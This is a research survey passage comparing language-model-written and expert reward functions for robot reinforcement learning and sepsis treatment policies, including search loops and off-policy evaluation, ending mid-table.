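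Researchers could test this by changing the tasks, as Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill did when they replaced the maze that Gemini 3 had already learned. Nobody seems to have run such a test comparing one-pass rewards with rewards written by experts. Until someone does, good results on old benchmarks are weak evidence that one-pass rewards will work on a new robot or in a new factory.

### Is reward engineering coming to an end?

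Su, Sun and Yu (2026) argue in *The End of Reward Engineering* that people will soon stop writing reward functions by hand. They focus on systems of several agents, where writing rewards is especially hard. If two robots lift a table together, the designer has to decide how much credit each one gets, and the right answer may change as both learn. They think people should state such goals in ordinary language and have a language model write the reward function.

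Most of their evidence doesn't concern first drafts or several agents. They cite Eureka, whose rewards beat human-written ones on 83% of 29 robot tasks, but those rewards came from a search loop rather than a first draft. They also cite the 94% success rates in *Text2Reward*, which come from movements that had no expert reward for comparison. And they wrongly say that a language model judges the agent's behaviour in Sun and colleagues' method. A program checks whether the reward function scores successful attempts above failed ones, so somebody still has to define success.

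Su and colleagues propose an experiment that would test their claim, but they haven't run it, although they estimate it would need only 500 to 1,000 GPU-hours. It would compare expert rewards, one-pass rewards, refined rewards and two older automated methods on multi-agent robot, traffic and resource-sharing tasks, with ten training runs per condition. They would use new versions of the environments to rule out memorised answers, and ask experts to check that the human-written rewards are good. They expect one-pass rewards to approach expert performance with about a tenth of the design time.

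Wang and colleagues take nearly the opposite view, that writing rewards with a language model is a debugging problem. In their view, the first draft often fails in recognisable ways, so the important work is finding and fixing the faults. Their results with a basic prompt support this, since a revised reward raised success on DoorKey-8×8 from 58.3% to 97.6%. Their later results, with a fuller prompt, support it less. The first drafts were better, and revision brought no statistically clear gain in any of the six combinations of model and task.

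Su and colleagues expect engineers to keep refining the models' drafts in the near future. Debugging doesn't have to be done by a person, however, so the two positions differ mainly on whether a first draft can be good enough to use without checking. All ten of DeepSeek V4 Pro's drafts for DoorKey-8×8 were good enough, but with the same prompt, its drafts for KeyCorridor ranged from excellent to nearly useless.

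## What search, ranking and refinement add

When drafts vary this much, the obvious remedy is to write several, train an agent on each and keep the best. If a draft works with probability p, at least one of n drafts works with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. On a task where 58% of drafts work, three drafts raise the chance to 93%. More elaborate searches also feed the training results back to the language model so that later drafts can improve on earlier ones.

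### Eureka, step by step

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *EUREKA*, built the best-known search loop around GPT-4 (the March 2023 version). Each round has five steps:

1. **Write.** GPT-4 gets a task description and the part of the environment's source code that defines the variables, without any existing reward code. It writes 16 reward functions, each of which also returns its terms separately.
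2. **Train.** A separate agent trains on each function that runs.
3. **Rank.** A program gives each agent a task score, such as a humanoid's forward progress or whether a pair of scissors is open, and picks the function with the highest score.
4. **Report.** The program lists the task score and the value of every reward term at intervals during training.
5. **Rewrite.** GPT-4 gets the winning function with this report and writes 16 new versions.

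Ma and colleagues ran five separate searches per task, each lasting five rounds. This produced up to 400 reward functions per task, each with its own training run.

GPT-4 receives a term-by-term report because it can't tell from a low task score which part of the reward is at fault. Suppose a reward function for turning an object adds a rotation term and a distance term, and the distance term stays at 0.98 throughout training. The agent can't learn anything from that term, and GPT-4's prompt includes advice to rescale, rewrite or drop it. When Ma and colleagues gave GPT-4 only the task score, the average result on nine tasks fell by 28.6%.

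### What the 83% counts

Eureka reports that its rewards beat the benchmarks' expert rewards on 83% of 29 simulated robot tasks, with an average improvement of 52%. The 83% seems to include ties, because in the detailed results Eureka's rewards matched or beat the expert rewards on all nine tasks from one benchmark and 15 of 20 from the other, which is 24 of 29, or 83%.

The 52% comes from a normalised score,

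(Eureka − sparse) / |expert − sparse|,

where each entry is the task score of agents trained on that reward, and "sparse" means training on the task score itself. If the task scores are 8 for Eureka, 6 for the expert and 2 for the sparse reward, the result is 6/4 = 1.5, an improvement of 50%. Ma and colleagues limited each task's result to between 0 and 3. One task can therefore add as much as 200% to the average but subtract at most 100%, and a few big wins can outweigh several losses.

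The results also come from the best of the five searches. However, Ma and colleagues retrained agents on the final rewards five times, which guards against picking a reward that did well once by chance. They also used learning settings that suited the expert rewards.

Eureka's first round is the most relevant to one-pass rewards. On both benchmarks, the best of that round's 16 reward functions did worse on average than the expert's, and Eureka overtook the experts only in later rounds. A single draft, with no others to choose from, would have done worse still.

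Ma and colleagues tested whether the feedback mattered, or just the number of attempts, by having GPT-4 write 32 first drafts with no revision. The best of these did worse than the best after two ordinary rounds, which also take 32 drafts, so the feedback added something that extra drafts didn't. Ma and colleagues published this result only as a graph, and we can't tell from it how 80 first drafts would compare with a full five-round search. The test also used GPT-4 in 2023, whose first drafts were probably worse than a current model's.

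### Refinement on the grid tasks

Wang and colleagues used a much smaller loop in their MiniGrid study. An agent trains for 500 episodes on Haiku 4.5's draft. If it succeeds at least 95% of the time, the loop keeps the draft. Otherwise, a program warns of reward hacking if the average reward is above 0.5 but the success rate is below 20%, and warns that the shaping may be too weak if both are below 0.1. Haiku then rewrites the function using the old code, the numbers, any warnings and a fixed list of common mistakes. After at most three rewrites, a new agent trains for the full 3,000 episodes.

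One draft reward function for DoorKey-8×8 gave the agent 0.01 for every step it held the key without opening the door, and the agent succeeded in 29% of trial episodes. Haiku removed that reward and added a bonus for getting further across the grid, which raised success to 67%. Larger bonuses raised it to 78%. The last version dropped the progress bonuses and penalised the agent for staying put for 60 steps. After full training with this version, the agent succeeded 99% of the time.

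Over ten runs, refinement raised the average success rate from 58.3% to 97.6% on DoorKey-8×8 and from 31.2% to 86.7% on KeyCorridor. But on LavaGap it raised success from 38.2% to 54.4%, which is below the 64.4% that agents reached without shaping.

The KeyCorridor figure is probably too high. Wang and colleagues reran the same procedure several times for other experiments, with three to five seeds each, and the averages ranged from 35% to 71%.

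### Which part of the loop helps?

Wang and colleagues then removed parts of the feedback to see which ones mattered. They also tried plain selection, in which Haiku wrote three independent drafts and the one with the best 500-episode trial went on to full training.

| Method | DoorKey-8×8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| One draft | 58.3% | 31.2% |
| Revision with success and reward numbers only | 68.6% | 11.5% |
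| Revision with numbers and the fixed list of mistakes | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| Revision with numbers, list and warnings | 97.6% | 86.7% |
| Best of three first drafts | 92.3% | 60.1% |

Numbers alone barely helped. Most of the benefit came with the fixed list, which includes advice such as not rewarding the agent at every step. The warnings may add a little more, but neither difference is statistically clear. On DoorKey-8×8, one run with the list ended at 1% success, and the other nine averaged about 97%, the same as the runs with warnings.

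This counts somewhat against the idea that refinement works by diagnosing faults, because the list doesn't depend on any training result and someone could put it in the first prompt.

Plain selection also did well, scoring 92.3% on DoorKey-8×8, which is almost exactly what we would expect from three drafts that each work 58% of the time. On KeyCorridor, refinement had a higher average than selection, but with ten runs the 27-point difference could be due to chance.

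Another control was a small search similar to Eureka. Haiku wrote two drafts, a program picked the better one after short trials, and Haiku then wrote two revisions from the numbers alone. This used four calls and 4,500 episodes, the same as the longest refinement run, and both methods had the fuller prompt that describes the whole interface. The search averaged 98.4% on DoorKey-8×8 and 61.7% on KeyCorridor, compared with 94.6% and 46.5% for refinement with warnings. Neither difference is statistically clear, but there is no sign that the warnings beat simple search.

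### How much could a better first prompt do?

The fairest test of refinement starts from a good first draft. Wang and colleagues gave three models the fuller prompt, including advice on common mistakes, and compared each first draft with its own refined version over ten runs:

| Model and task | First draft | Refined | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5, DoorKey-8×8 | 79.2% | 94.6% | +15.4 (−5.5 to 43.8) |
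| Haiku 4.5, KeyCorridor | 52.1% | 46.5% | −5.6 (−40.3 to 30.5) |
| Opus 5, DoorKey-8×8 | 91.1% | 99.9% | +8.8 (−0.3 to 26.7) |
| Opus 5, KeyCorridor | 84.2% | 99.9% | +15.7 (3.7 to 29.4) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, DoorKey-8×8 | 99.5% | 99.6% | +0.1 (−0.8 to 1.3) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, KeyCorridor | 62.7% | 77.9% | +15.2 (−25.1 to 51.9) |

None of the six changes is significant after a correction for testing six things at once. (Without one, six independent tests at the 5% level would give at least one false positive about a quarter of the time.)

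Refinement may still have had an effect. For Opus 5 on KeyCorridor, four runs improved and six stayed the same. With only four changed runs, the test's lowest possible p-value is 2/2⁴ = 0.125, so it could not have found a significant effect however large the improvements were. After refinement, Opus 5's runs were all close to 100% on both tasks. For a user who needs one working reward, the change in the average may understate the benefit of removing the occasional bad draft.

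The fuller prompt alone raised Haiku's first drafts by 20.9 points on each task, which is 53% of the original gap between one-pass and refined rewards on DoorKey-8×8 and 38% on KeyCorridor. Opus 5's first drafts closed 83% of the gap on DoorKey-8×8 and 95% on KeyCorridor, though some of that comes from using a stronger model. These shares are rough because the underlying averages are very uncertain, and the KeyCorridor shares may be too low because the 86.7% target looks inflated. Still, a good prompt probably provides around half of the improvement that refinement seemed to add for Haiku, and a good prompt with a better model can provide most of it.

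Whether a search works can also depend on the prompt. In *Text2Touch*, Field, Yang and colleagues (2025) adapted Eureka to a four-fingered robot hand with touch sensors. The hand has to turn an object about a chosen axis while holding it off the palm, sometimes with the hand upside down. They ran the same search with five language models and four prompts, producing 2,000 reward functions. With Eureka's original prompt, each model's best reward produced less than a fifth of a rotation per episode.

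Two changes to the prompt fixed this. One listed all the environment's variables, about 70, with their types. The other let the model scale the bonus for success and the penalty for failure, whereas Eureka had added a fixed bonus afterwards. With both changes, every model produced a reward that led to more than five rotations in simulation, compared with 4.9 for the expert reward.

Field and colleagues then tested three of the resulting policies on the real hand with ten household objects. Agents trained on the expert reward averaged 0.99 rotations before dropping the object or running out of time. The average was 1.18 for those trained on GPT-4o's reward, 1.28 for Gemini 1.5 Flash's and 1.37 for DeepSeek-R1's. This is good evidence that rewards from a search can work outside a simulator, although each model-written reward was the best of 100 candidates, and agents trained on the expert reward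 did better in some hand positions.

### Whole searches can fail too

A search loop reduces the risk of a bad draft, but one search can still end badly. Cardenoso and Caarls ran ten complete searches per task with their system, LEARN-Opt, using GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model. Each search had five rounds of eight candidates. They then trained agents on each final reward with four new seeds:

| Task and score | Simulator's default reward | Average of ten searches | Best of ten |
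|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, forward speed | 7.04 | 5.30 | 8.07 |
| Humanoid, forward speed | 5.79 | 4.46 | 5.42 |
| Cabinet, share of steps with drawer open | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.52 |

The average search did worse than the default reward on all five tasks tested, and so did the average Eureka search in the same experiment. Eureka's 83% came from the best of five searches with a larger model, so it doesn't measure how well an average search performs.

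LEARN-Opt doesn't need a human-written task score. Language models write three scoring programs from the task description, and the programs vote on the best candidate. But Cardenoso and Caarls used their own scores to find the best of the ten searches, so a user without such a score couldn't choose as reliably. When they used their own score inside the search loop, the average Ant result rose from 5.30 to 7.01 and the standard deviation across searches fell from 2.50 to 0.41, which suggests that a good score helps more here than extra searching.

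### When an early ranking can mislead

To save time, most loops rank rewards after short trials. Field and colleagues trained with each candidate reward for 150 million steps, under 2% of the 8 billion in a full run. This works only if the reward that looks best early is also best later, which may not be true. For example, a reward for moving toward a drawer handle helps an untrained robot, which would learn nothing from a reward given only for opening the drawer. Once the robot can reliably grip the handle, the reward for opening the drawer may be the better guide.

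In *RHYVE*, Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this on a cabinet-opening task with three candidate rewards. They copied a partly trained agent, trained each copy briefly on a different reward and compared the copies on the same score. Early in training, the ranking was unstable or favoured a dense reward. Later, a reward closer to the real task consistently ranked first. Longer trials identified that reward as the best earlier in training, but used more compute.

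Wu and colleagues then trained agents on the dense reward first and switched to the other reward after a fixed warm-up. These agents reached a peak success score of 0.389 and a final score of 0.163, against 0.215 and 0.022 for agents trained on the later reward throughout. Giving the latter group as much extra training as the comparisons had required raised its peak to 0.339, but its final score was still only 0.019. These results come from eight seeds and varied widely between them. With rewards written by language models, the same warm-up helped a lot in one set of candidates and only a little in another, and Wu and colleagues don't recommend it as a general rule.

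The MiniGrid study may show the same problem. On KeyCorridor, refinement led to success rates of 49% with trials of 300 episodes, 40% with 500 and 100% with 800, but with only three seeds each, this is weak evidence at best.

### A ranking inherits the faults of its score

A search loop keeps the reward functions that score highest, whether or not they produce the intended behaviour. One of Eureka's tasks is to pick up a block and put it in a bucket, but the success test checks only that the two are close together, so a robot that dragged the bucket to the block would pass.

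In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) show that a robot can pass a success test without doing the task as instructed. A simulated humanoid had to walk to a package, stand behind it, keep contact and push it to a target. Robots trained on the expert reward and on Eureka's reward kicked or threw the package instead. Lee and colleagues write in one place that both robots passed the success test, but elsewhere that the expert's robot didn't complete the delivery. Eureka's robot did get the package to the target, so the score didn't reflect the mistake and the search had no signal to correct it.

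Their own system also uses video. GPT-5 splits the instruction into subtasks, scores each trained agent on every subtask from 0 to 1 using recordings, and explains the scores. The system keeps the reward function with the highest average score, and GPT-5 revises it. In the package task, an early agent leaned its torso on the box to push it to the target. Its success rate was 100%, but its alignment score, which measures how well it followed the instruction, was only 0.30. GPT-5 identified the weak hand contact and multiplied the reward for moving the box by the smaller of the two hands' contact values, so moving the box without both hands earned no reward. Alignment rose to 0.68, compared with 0.28 for Eureka and 0.08 for the expert reward.

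Across four humanoid tasks, Lee and colleagues report an average alignment of 0.70 for their system and 0.47 for Eureka, though their system's success rate was slightly lower. On 12 simpler tabletop tasks, the two systems' alignment scores were close, at 0.95 and 0.87. A video judge avoids the faults of a success test but has faults of its own. GPT-4.1, which produced these alignment scores, may overlook some of the same faults as GPT-5, since both are OpenAI models.

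Human feedback can also replace the score. In one experiment, Ma and colleagues had a person watch a humanoid run and describe in everyday language what to change. The resulting humanoid ran a little slower than Eureka's best, but a large majority of 20 viewers preferred it.

Revision can do harm when the score guiding it doesn't suit the task. Two of Wang and colleagues' tasks, in which simulated robots run or hop forward, have no success test, so their program recorded a success rate of 0 alongside rewards of about 2,000. The program flagged reward hacking in every round, and Haiku responded by removing useful terms. On the hopping task, this refinement gave a return of 525, compared with 882 from training longer on the default reward.

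### What a search costs

Nearly all of the cost is in training agents. The table leaves out the final training run, which one-pass rewards need as well.

| Search | Reward functions per search | Trial training |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, refinement | 1 to 4 | Up to 1,500 episodes, half of a final run |
| Field and colleagues | 20 | 3 billion steps, over a third of a final run |
| Lee and colleagues, humanoid tasks | 40 | 400 million steps |
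| Ma and colleagues | 80 | Up to 80 training runs, under a day on eight GPUs |

At Wang and colleagues' average of two cents per call, 400 reward functions would cost about $8, whereas Eureka's five searches could occupy eight data-centre GPUs for several days. In two of Lee and colleagues' tasks, increasing the candidates per round from one to eight raised the average success rate from 20% to 100%, but every extra candidate needs its own training run.

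This much training is practical only because the trials run in fast simulators. The robot hand in *Text2Touch* takes 20 steps per second, so a single trial of 150 million steps would last about 87 days on the real hand, and someone would have to put the object back each time it fell. Field and colleagues therefore ran the whole search in simulation.

A hospital can't let dozens of half-trained agents choose drug doses for real patients to find out which reward function works best. It has to rank reward functions by using records of past treatment to estimate how patients would have fared under another policy.

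## Hand-written rewards for treatment decisions and how their policies are judged

Sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, is the usual test case for reinforcement learning in intensive care. Doctors keep the blood pressure up with intravenous fluid and vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. Too much of either can harm the patient, and experts still disagree about the right doses.

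### Learning doses from old records

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, built the best-known system, the AI Clinician. They used the records of 17,083 intensive care admissions at a Boston hospital. They divided each patient's data, which covered 48 variables such as heart rate and laboratory results, into four-hour steps over at most 72 hours. Newer studies, including *medR*, often use hourly steps.

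At every step the agent chooses one of five levels of fluid and one of five levels of vasopressor, giving 25 possible actions. The lowest level of each is no treatment, and the other four divide the range of doses that doctors gave into quarters.

Experimenting on patients would be unethical, so the agent learns from records of doctors' past decisions, an approach called *offline reinforcement learning*. The records show how each patient fared under the treatment they received, but not how they would have fared under another.

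### Outcome, process and combined rewards

Komorowski and colleagues used an *outcome reward*. It is 0 at every step except the last, where it is

+100 if the patient survives, −100 if the patient dies.

This reward reflects only whether the patient survives. Someone who goes home within a week and someone who leaves hospital on dialysis both count as +100. In *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026) checked how closely such a reward follows other signs of recovery. Its correlation was 0.38 with the number of days free of organ support in the first week, and only −0.08 with the time a patient took to recover from shock. The reward also doesn't show which of up to 18 decisions affected the outcome.

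Even a reward based on survival needs a cut-off date for counting deaths. Komorowski and colleagues counted deaths within 90 days. *medR* counts only deaths before discharge from intensive care, on the grounds that an agent can't control what happens two months later. But under this rule, a patient who dies on an ordinary ward the day after leaving intensive care counts as a success.

A *process reward* pays for changes in the patient's condition at every step. Researchers often measure the condition with SOFA (Sequential Organ Failure Assessment), a score that rates six organ systems from 0 to 4 and adds them up, so that 24 is the worst. The simplest version is

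r = SOFAₜ − SOFAₜ₊₁,

which pays 2 when the score falls from 9 to 7. This is potential-based shaping with minus the SOFA score as the potential, so without discounting the return is just the first score minus the last. A patient who goes from 9 to 7 and dies a week later therefore earns 2, while one who stays at 9 and survives earns 0.

Predicted risk of death can take the place of SOFA. Lu, Shahn and colleagues (2020), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?*, used the fall in the log-odds of dying within 30 days, where f is the probability that a separate model predicts:

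r = ln[fₜ / (1 − fₜ)] − ln[fₜ₊₁ / (1 − fₜ₊₁)]

Lowering the predicted risk of death from 20% to 10% earns a reward of about 0.81. The reward therefore accounts for survival again, but any error in the prediction model becomes an error in the reward.

Short-term rewards may better match what doctors aim for hour by hour. *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021) compared a reward based on mortality with one for correcting immediate problems with circulation. The short-term reward was closer to current treatment guidelines and led to policies closer to doctors' decisions.

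A *combined reward* adds the two types together with weights. *Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses

r = −0.1 SOFAₜ − (SOFAₜ₊₁ − SOFAₜ) − 2 tanh(lactateₜ₊₁ − lactateₜ),

plus 25 at the end for survival or minus 25 for death. Lactate builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen, and tanh squeezes any change into the range from −1 to 1. If a patient's SOFA score rises from 8 to 10 and lactate rises by 1, the reward is −0.8 − 2 − 1.5 = −4.3.

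The rewards for survival and death differ by 50, which equals a 50-point change on a scale that stops at 24. *medR* criticises combined rewards for this, because the final reward can outweigh the step rewards that were meant to help. Step rewards carry more weight relative to the final reward in *Reinforcement Learning for Intraoperative Hypotension Management*, which deals with blood pressure during surgery. The agent gets 15 if the patient avoids kidney injury and −15 if not, and it loses 1.75 for every step with low blood pressure. About 17 such steps cancel out the benefit of avoiding kidney injury.

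Shrinking the final reward can also create the same incentive that led the robot to learn to fall, because a quick death can then score higher than a slow recovery. The term −0.1 SOFAₜ subtracts one point per step while a patient with a score of 10 remains alive and ill. If the final reward were ±5 instead of ±25, survival after more than ten such steps would give a lower total reward than immediate death.

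None of these formulas charges for the treatment itself, so a policy can earn the same reward with more drugs than necessary.

### How doses change with the reward

Lu and colleagues trained agents on records of 7,956 patients and compared the short-term reward above with a long-term one. The long-term reward combines survival time with the SOFA score at the end of the stay, and a constant C sets how much survival time counts. At every value of C, agents trained with the long-term reward gave high doses of fluid more often than those trained with the short-term reward, but their policies varied considerably with C. With C = 100, the agent gave the highest level of fluid 40% of the time. Doctors could have used that level at most about a quarter of the time, because it covers only the top quarter of their own doses.

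*Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment* used the same method with seven rewards, built from three sets of indicators for diagnosing sepsis. Estimated mortality ranged from 11.3% to 17.2%, compared with 14.5% for doctors. One set alone led to 17.2% and another to 14.7%, but adding the two together gave the lowest estimate, 11.3%. Regrouping a few indicators seems unlikely to change mortality by six percentage points, so the range may reflect unreliable estimates as much as differences in treatment.

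The largest test of weights involved a different disease. Roggeveen, el Hassouni and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine*, trained agents to set ventilators, using the records of 1,118 Dutch admissions with COVID-19. Their reward combined step rewards for gas exchange with a final reward based on death, length of stay and where the patient went afterwards. They tried six weightings of the two parts, from 0.25 to 8. Of 138,240 policies, 17,182 looked good under the weighting they were trained on, but 44% of those did poorly under the other weightings. The 32-fold range of weights is wide, but nobody knows where in it the right weight lies.

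Choices unrelated to the reward can change the doses just as much. When Lu and colleagues switched from one-hour to four-hour steps, their agent recommended vasopressors 40% more often. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) sorted patients into 100 groups of similar condition, then repeated the sorting from different random starting points. The resulting policies matched the original one on only 26% of treatment choices. If a dose changes after a weight is changed, that is therefore weak evidence about the weight's effect unless the training has been repeated several times. Lu and colleagues used five restarts and found that the long-term rewards gave much less consistent policies than the short-term one.

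Agents trained with several different rewards give the sickest patients less treatment than doctors do. Gottesman and colleagues saw this with an outcome reward and Lu and colleagues with predicted risk, and *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes it for a reward based on SOFA. So the reward is probably not the main cause. Gottesman and colleagues point to the records, in which most very ill patients got high doses and many of them died. Hardly any records show such patients going untreated, so the algorithm has no bad outcomes to count against that option.

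Rare treatments can also look more effective than they are. *Towards Effective Patient Simulators* describes a sepsis simulator built from patient records in which some treatments appeared only a few times, always with a good outcome. In the simulator, these treatments became "silver bullets" that guaranteed survival.

### Estimating a policy's value from other people's decisions

*Off-policy evaluation* estimates how well a new policy would do from records of decisions that someone else made. The most common method here is *weighted importance sampling*. It gives each recorded patient a weight, which says how much more likely the new policy would have been than the doctors to make the decisions in that patient's record:

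w = ∏ₜ π_new(aₜ | sₜ) / π_doctors(aₜ | sₜ)

Here π(a | s) is the probability of choosing action a for a patient in state s. The estimated value of the policy is the weighted average of the patients' returns G:

V = Σ wᵢGᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Take three patients with one decision each, and suppose doctors had a 40% chance of choosing the treatment that each one got. If the new policy would choose those treatments with probabilities of 20%, 80% and 0%, the weights are 0.5, 2 and 0. The first and third patients survived and the second died, so their returns are +100, −100 and +100. The estimate is

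(0.5 × 100 − 2 × 100 + 0 × 100) / 2.5 = (50 − 200 + 0) / 2.5 = −60.

The second patient has 2/2.5 = 80% of the weight. If that patient had lived, the estimate would have been +100, the highest possible value. The third patient survived but contributes nothing to the estimate, because the new policy would never have given the treatment they received.

Real records have many decisions per patient, and the ratios multiply. If the new policy is 20% more likely than the doctors to make each of one patient's 13 decisions, that patient's weight is 1.2¹³ ≈ 10.7. If it is 20% less likely to make each of another patient's 13 decisions, that patient's weight is 0.8¹³ ≈ 0.055. The first patient then counts almost 200 times as much as the second, even though the policy differs only moderately from the doctors on each decision.

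The problem gets worse when the policy picks a single action in each state, because one disagreement with the doctors makes a patient's whole weight zero. Gottesman and colleagues had 3,855 patients in their test data, and on average only 25 had a weight above zero under the learned policy. These patients stayed for an average of 3.7 steps, compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy that always picked the doctors' most common action left only 167 patients with a weight above zero.

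The patients who remain can be unusual in ways that make a policy's rating misleading. In the same experiment, one version of the method rated a policy of never giving fluid or vasopressors above all the others, including the doctors', because the only records that matched it came from patients who hadn't needed treatment.

Komorowski and colleagues avoided zero weights by assuming their policy follows its recommendation 99% of the time and spreads the other 1% over the remaining 24 actions. Every patient then has a nonzero weight, but a single disagreement still divides it by about 2,400 (0.99 against 0.01/24). With this method, they estimated a value of 84.5 for the AI Clinician and 56.9 for doctors in a second set of 79,073 admissions, on the scale from −100 to +100. Komorowski, Celi and Faisal worked on the AI Clinician and also co-wrote Gottesman and colleagues' critique.

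Other methods fill gaps in the data with a model of how patients respond to treatment, which makes the estimates less variable but can make them too optimistic. In Gottesman and colleagues' setup, the model's estimate for the learned policy was about 70, even though a value of about 50 would mean that nobody died. All these methods also assume that the records contain whatever influenced both the treatment and the outcome. If doctors gave more fluid to patients who looked sicker than their recorded measurements suggested, the fluid will appear to have caused those patients' worse outcomes.

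Keeping the policy close to the doctors' makes the estimate more trustworthy. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) used a language model trained to imitate doctors to propose several doses, and a second program picked the one with the highest estimated value. Fewer of the weights became extreme enough to need capping than when the second program chose freely. However, such a policy can't find a treatment far from current practice.

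### Which reward should do the scoring?

The return G in the formula has to come from some reward function, and the estimate depends on which. Suppose that during the recorded treatment the SOFA scores of the three patients above fell by 1, 6 and 0 points, and that the second patient died later. With the process reward, the same policy gets

(0.5 × 1 + 2 × 6 + 0 × 0) / 2.5 = 5,

an average improvement of five points on SOFA. With the outcome reward it got −60. If one team trains on survival and another on SOFA and each scores its policy with its own reward, the two numbers can't show which policy is better. Using either team's reward for both would favour that team. Tan and colleagues call such comparisons "ill-posed" for this reason.

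A fair comparison therefore needs a third standard, fixed in advance. *medR* scores every policy with a separate reward, written by the language model DeepSeek-R1 and not used to train any of them. On sepsis, the policy trained on the outcome reward scored −45.3, the one trained on the combined reward −17.7, and the one trained on the process reward −13.1, while the doctors scored −54.5. *medR* takes this as evidence that mortality is a poor training signal. But the third standard may not be neutral. If DeepSeek-R1's reward mostly measures vital signs and laboratory values, policies trained on similar measurements will score better, and the doctors may have come last only because they were aiming at something else.

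Roggeveen and colleagues score each policy under several weightings, which catches policies that depend on one particular weight. But all the weightings use the same reward terms, so this method would miss a fault in one of the terms.

Tan and colleagues chose outcomes that doctors care about regardless of any reward, such as death and days free of organ support. The new policy hadn't treated any of the patients in the records, so they checked whether patients did better when their doctors' doses were closer to the policy's. For deaths, the coefficient was about 0.50 both for the policy trained on the mortality reward and for the one trained on a reward combining SOFA, lactate and survival, so this test couldn't distinguish between the two policies.

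### Agreement with doctors

Checking whether patients do better when their doses are close to a policy's recommendations can make a bad policy look good. Komorowski and colleagues reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose doses matched the AI Clinician's. Gottesman and colleagues plotted the same kind of curve for their own learned policy and found the same pattern. They also plotted it for a policy that picks doses at random and for one that never treats anybody. All three curves looked remarkably similar, and for vasopressors the researchers couldn't tell them apart. Sicker patients get higher doses and die more often, so patients whose doses are close to any low recommendation tend to survive.

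Tan and colleagues adjusted for how ill patients were at the start, and in their data a random policy showed only weak associations. The adjustment is an improvement, but it doesn't account for patients who got worse later and received higher doses as a result. They also didn't include a policy of never treating.

*medR* uses a simpler measure, the share of decisions on which the policy matches the doctors, counting only patients who survived. For sepsis, agreement on both drugs together was 25.4% with the outcome reward and 27.5% with both the process and the combined reward. Picking among the 25 actions at random would give 4%. For vasopressors alone, agreement was about 78% with all three rewards. Even a policy that never gave vasopressors would match the doctors about 83% of the time in the records on which Komorowski and colleagues tested the AI Clinician, because patients in those records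 were on vasopressors only 17% of the time.

Checking how often a policy agrees with doctors' decisions for patients who survived can reveal a policy that does something strange to patients who were recovering well. It can't show that a policy is better than the doctors, because a perfect copy of them would score 100% and any improvement would lower the score. Survival also doesn't prove that a decision was right, since some patients live despite poor treatment. The measure leaves out the patients who died, whom a better policy would most need to treat differently.

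### Tests in hospitals

Promising estimates from old treatment records are common. *Deep reinforcement learning extracts the optimal sepsis treatment policy from treatment records* (2024) puts its policy's survival rate up to 10.03% above the doctors', with a warning that the result may not apply directly to patients because the test used only a database. Pei and colleagues' policy beat the doctors by 0.214 on their reward scale (95% interval 0.091 to 0.300), also on old records. There seems to be no published randomised trial of a reinforcement-learning policy for sepsis doses. By November 2025, there had been only about ten trials of any kind of computer advice in adult intensive care.

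The AI Clinician has come closest to clinical use. According to Veeva's *Passive Evaluation in Operational Environment of the AI Clinician Decision Support System*, its first hospital study, XP1, ran in "shadow mode" at two NHS Trusts, so the doctors on duty didn't see the system's recommendations. FindATrial's *AI tool for personalized sepsis treatment recommendations* lists a planned enrolment of 15, which is enough to test the software and look for dangerous advice but far too few to measure an effect on survival. Syfrah describes the next study, XP2, which is meant to run the system in real time at patients' bedsides in four intensive care units. No results from XP2 seem to be public yet.

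Doctors might not follow a policy's advice. HospiMedica's *AI Based System to Recommend Clinical Treatments for Sepsis Patients in ICU* describes an experiment in which 24 clinicians used the AI Clinician's recommendations on four simulated patients. Most accepted parts of a recommendation and rejected others. A hospital trial would therefore test how doctors perform when they can consult the policy, while off-policy evaluation estimates what would happen if everyone followed it exactly.

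Such a trial would also need about 1,700 patients in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 14.5% to 11.3%, the best of the seven estimates above.

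## Language-model rewards for treatment decisions in intensive care

*medR*, from February 2026, seems to be the only study in intensive care that trains policies on both one-pass rewards and expert rewards. It calls the results of one-pass code "consistently suboptimal", but in its value estimates, one-pass rewards score higher than some expert rewards and lower than others.

### Eight rewards for three treatments

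The researchers used records from three kinds of treatment:

- **Sepsis.** The agent chooses among the usual 25 combinations of doses. The records cover 7,501 patients.
- **Ventilation.** The agent chooses among 18 combinations of three ventilator settings: the oxygen level, the volume of each breath and the pressure left in the lungs after it. The records cover 2,168 patients.
- **Dialysis.** The agent sets the flow rate of a machine that filters the blood continuously. The records cover 857 patients.

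The researchers trained policies on eight rewards for each treatment, including three expert rewards of the usual types (outcome, process and combined). They found no published outcome or combined reward for dialysis, so they borrowed an outcome reward from sepsis research, +100 for survival and −100 for death, and added it to a published process reward based on kidney function. The expert rewards for dialysis are therefore partly the researchers' own design.

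GPT-5 and Qwen3-Max, an Alibaba model, each wrote one reward as a Python function in a single pass, using a task description and a list of variables. In a sixth condition, direct scoring, GPT-OSS-20B (a small OpenAI model with downloadable weights) read the patient records and assigned the rewards itself. The last two rewards come from the researchers' own structured method, also called medR, which they ran with GPT-OSS-20B and with GPT-4.

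The table gives the estimated value of each policy with its 95% interval. Values closer to zero are better.

| Reward | Sepsis | Ventilation | Dialysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' own decisions | −54.50 (−55.49 to −53.51) | −56.94 (−57.29 to −56.59) | −87.61 (−92.51 to −82.83) |
| Expert, outcome | −45.34 (−46.53 to −44.02) | −31.06 (−32.90 to −29.20) | −34.95 (−51.31 to −17.35) |
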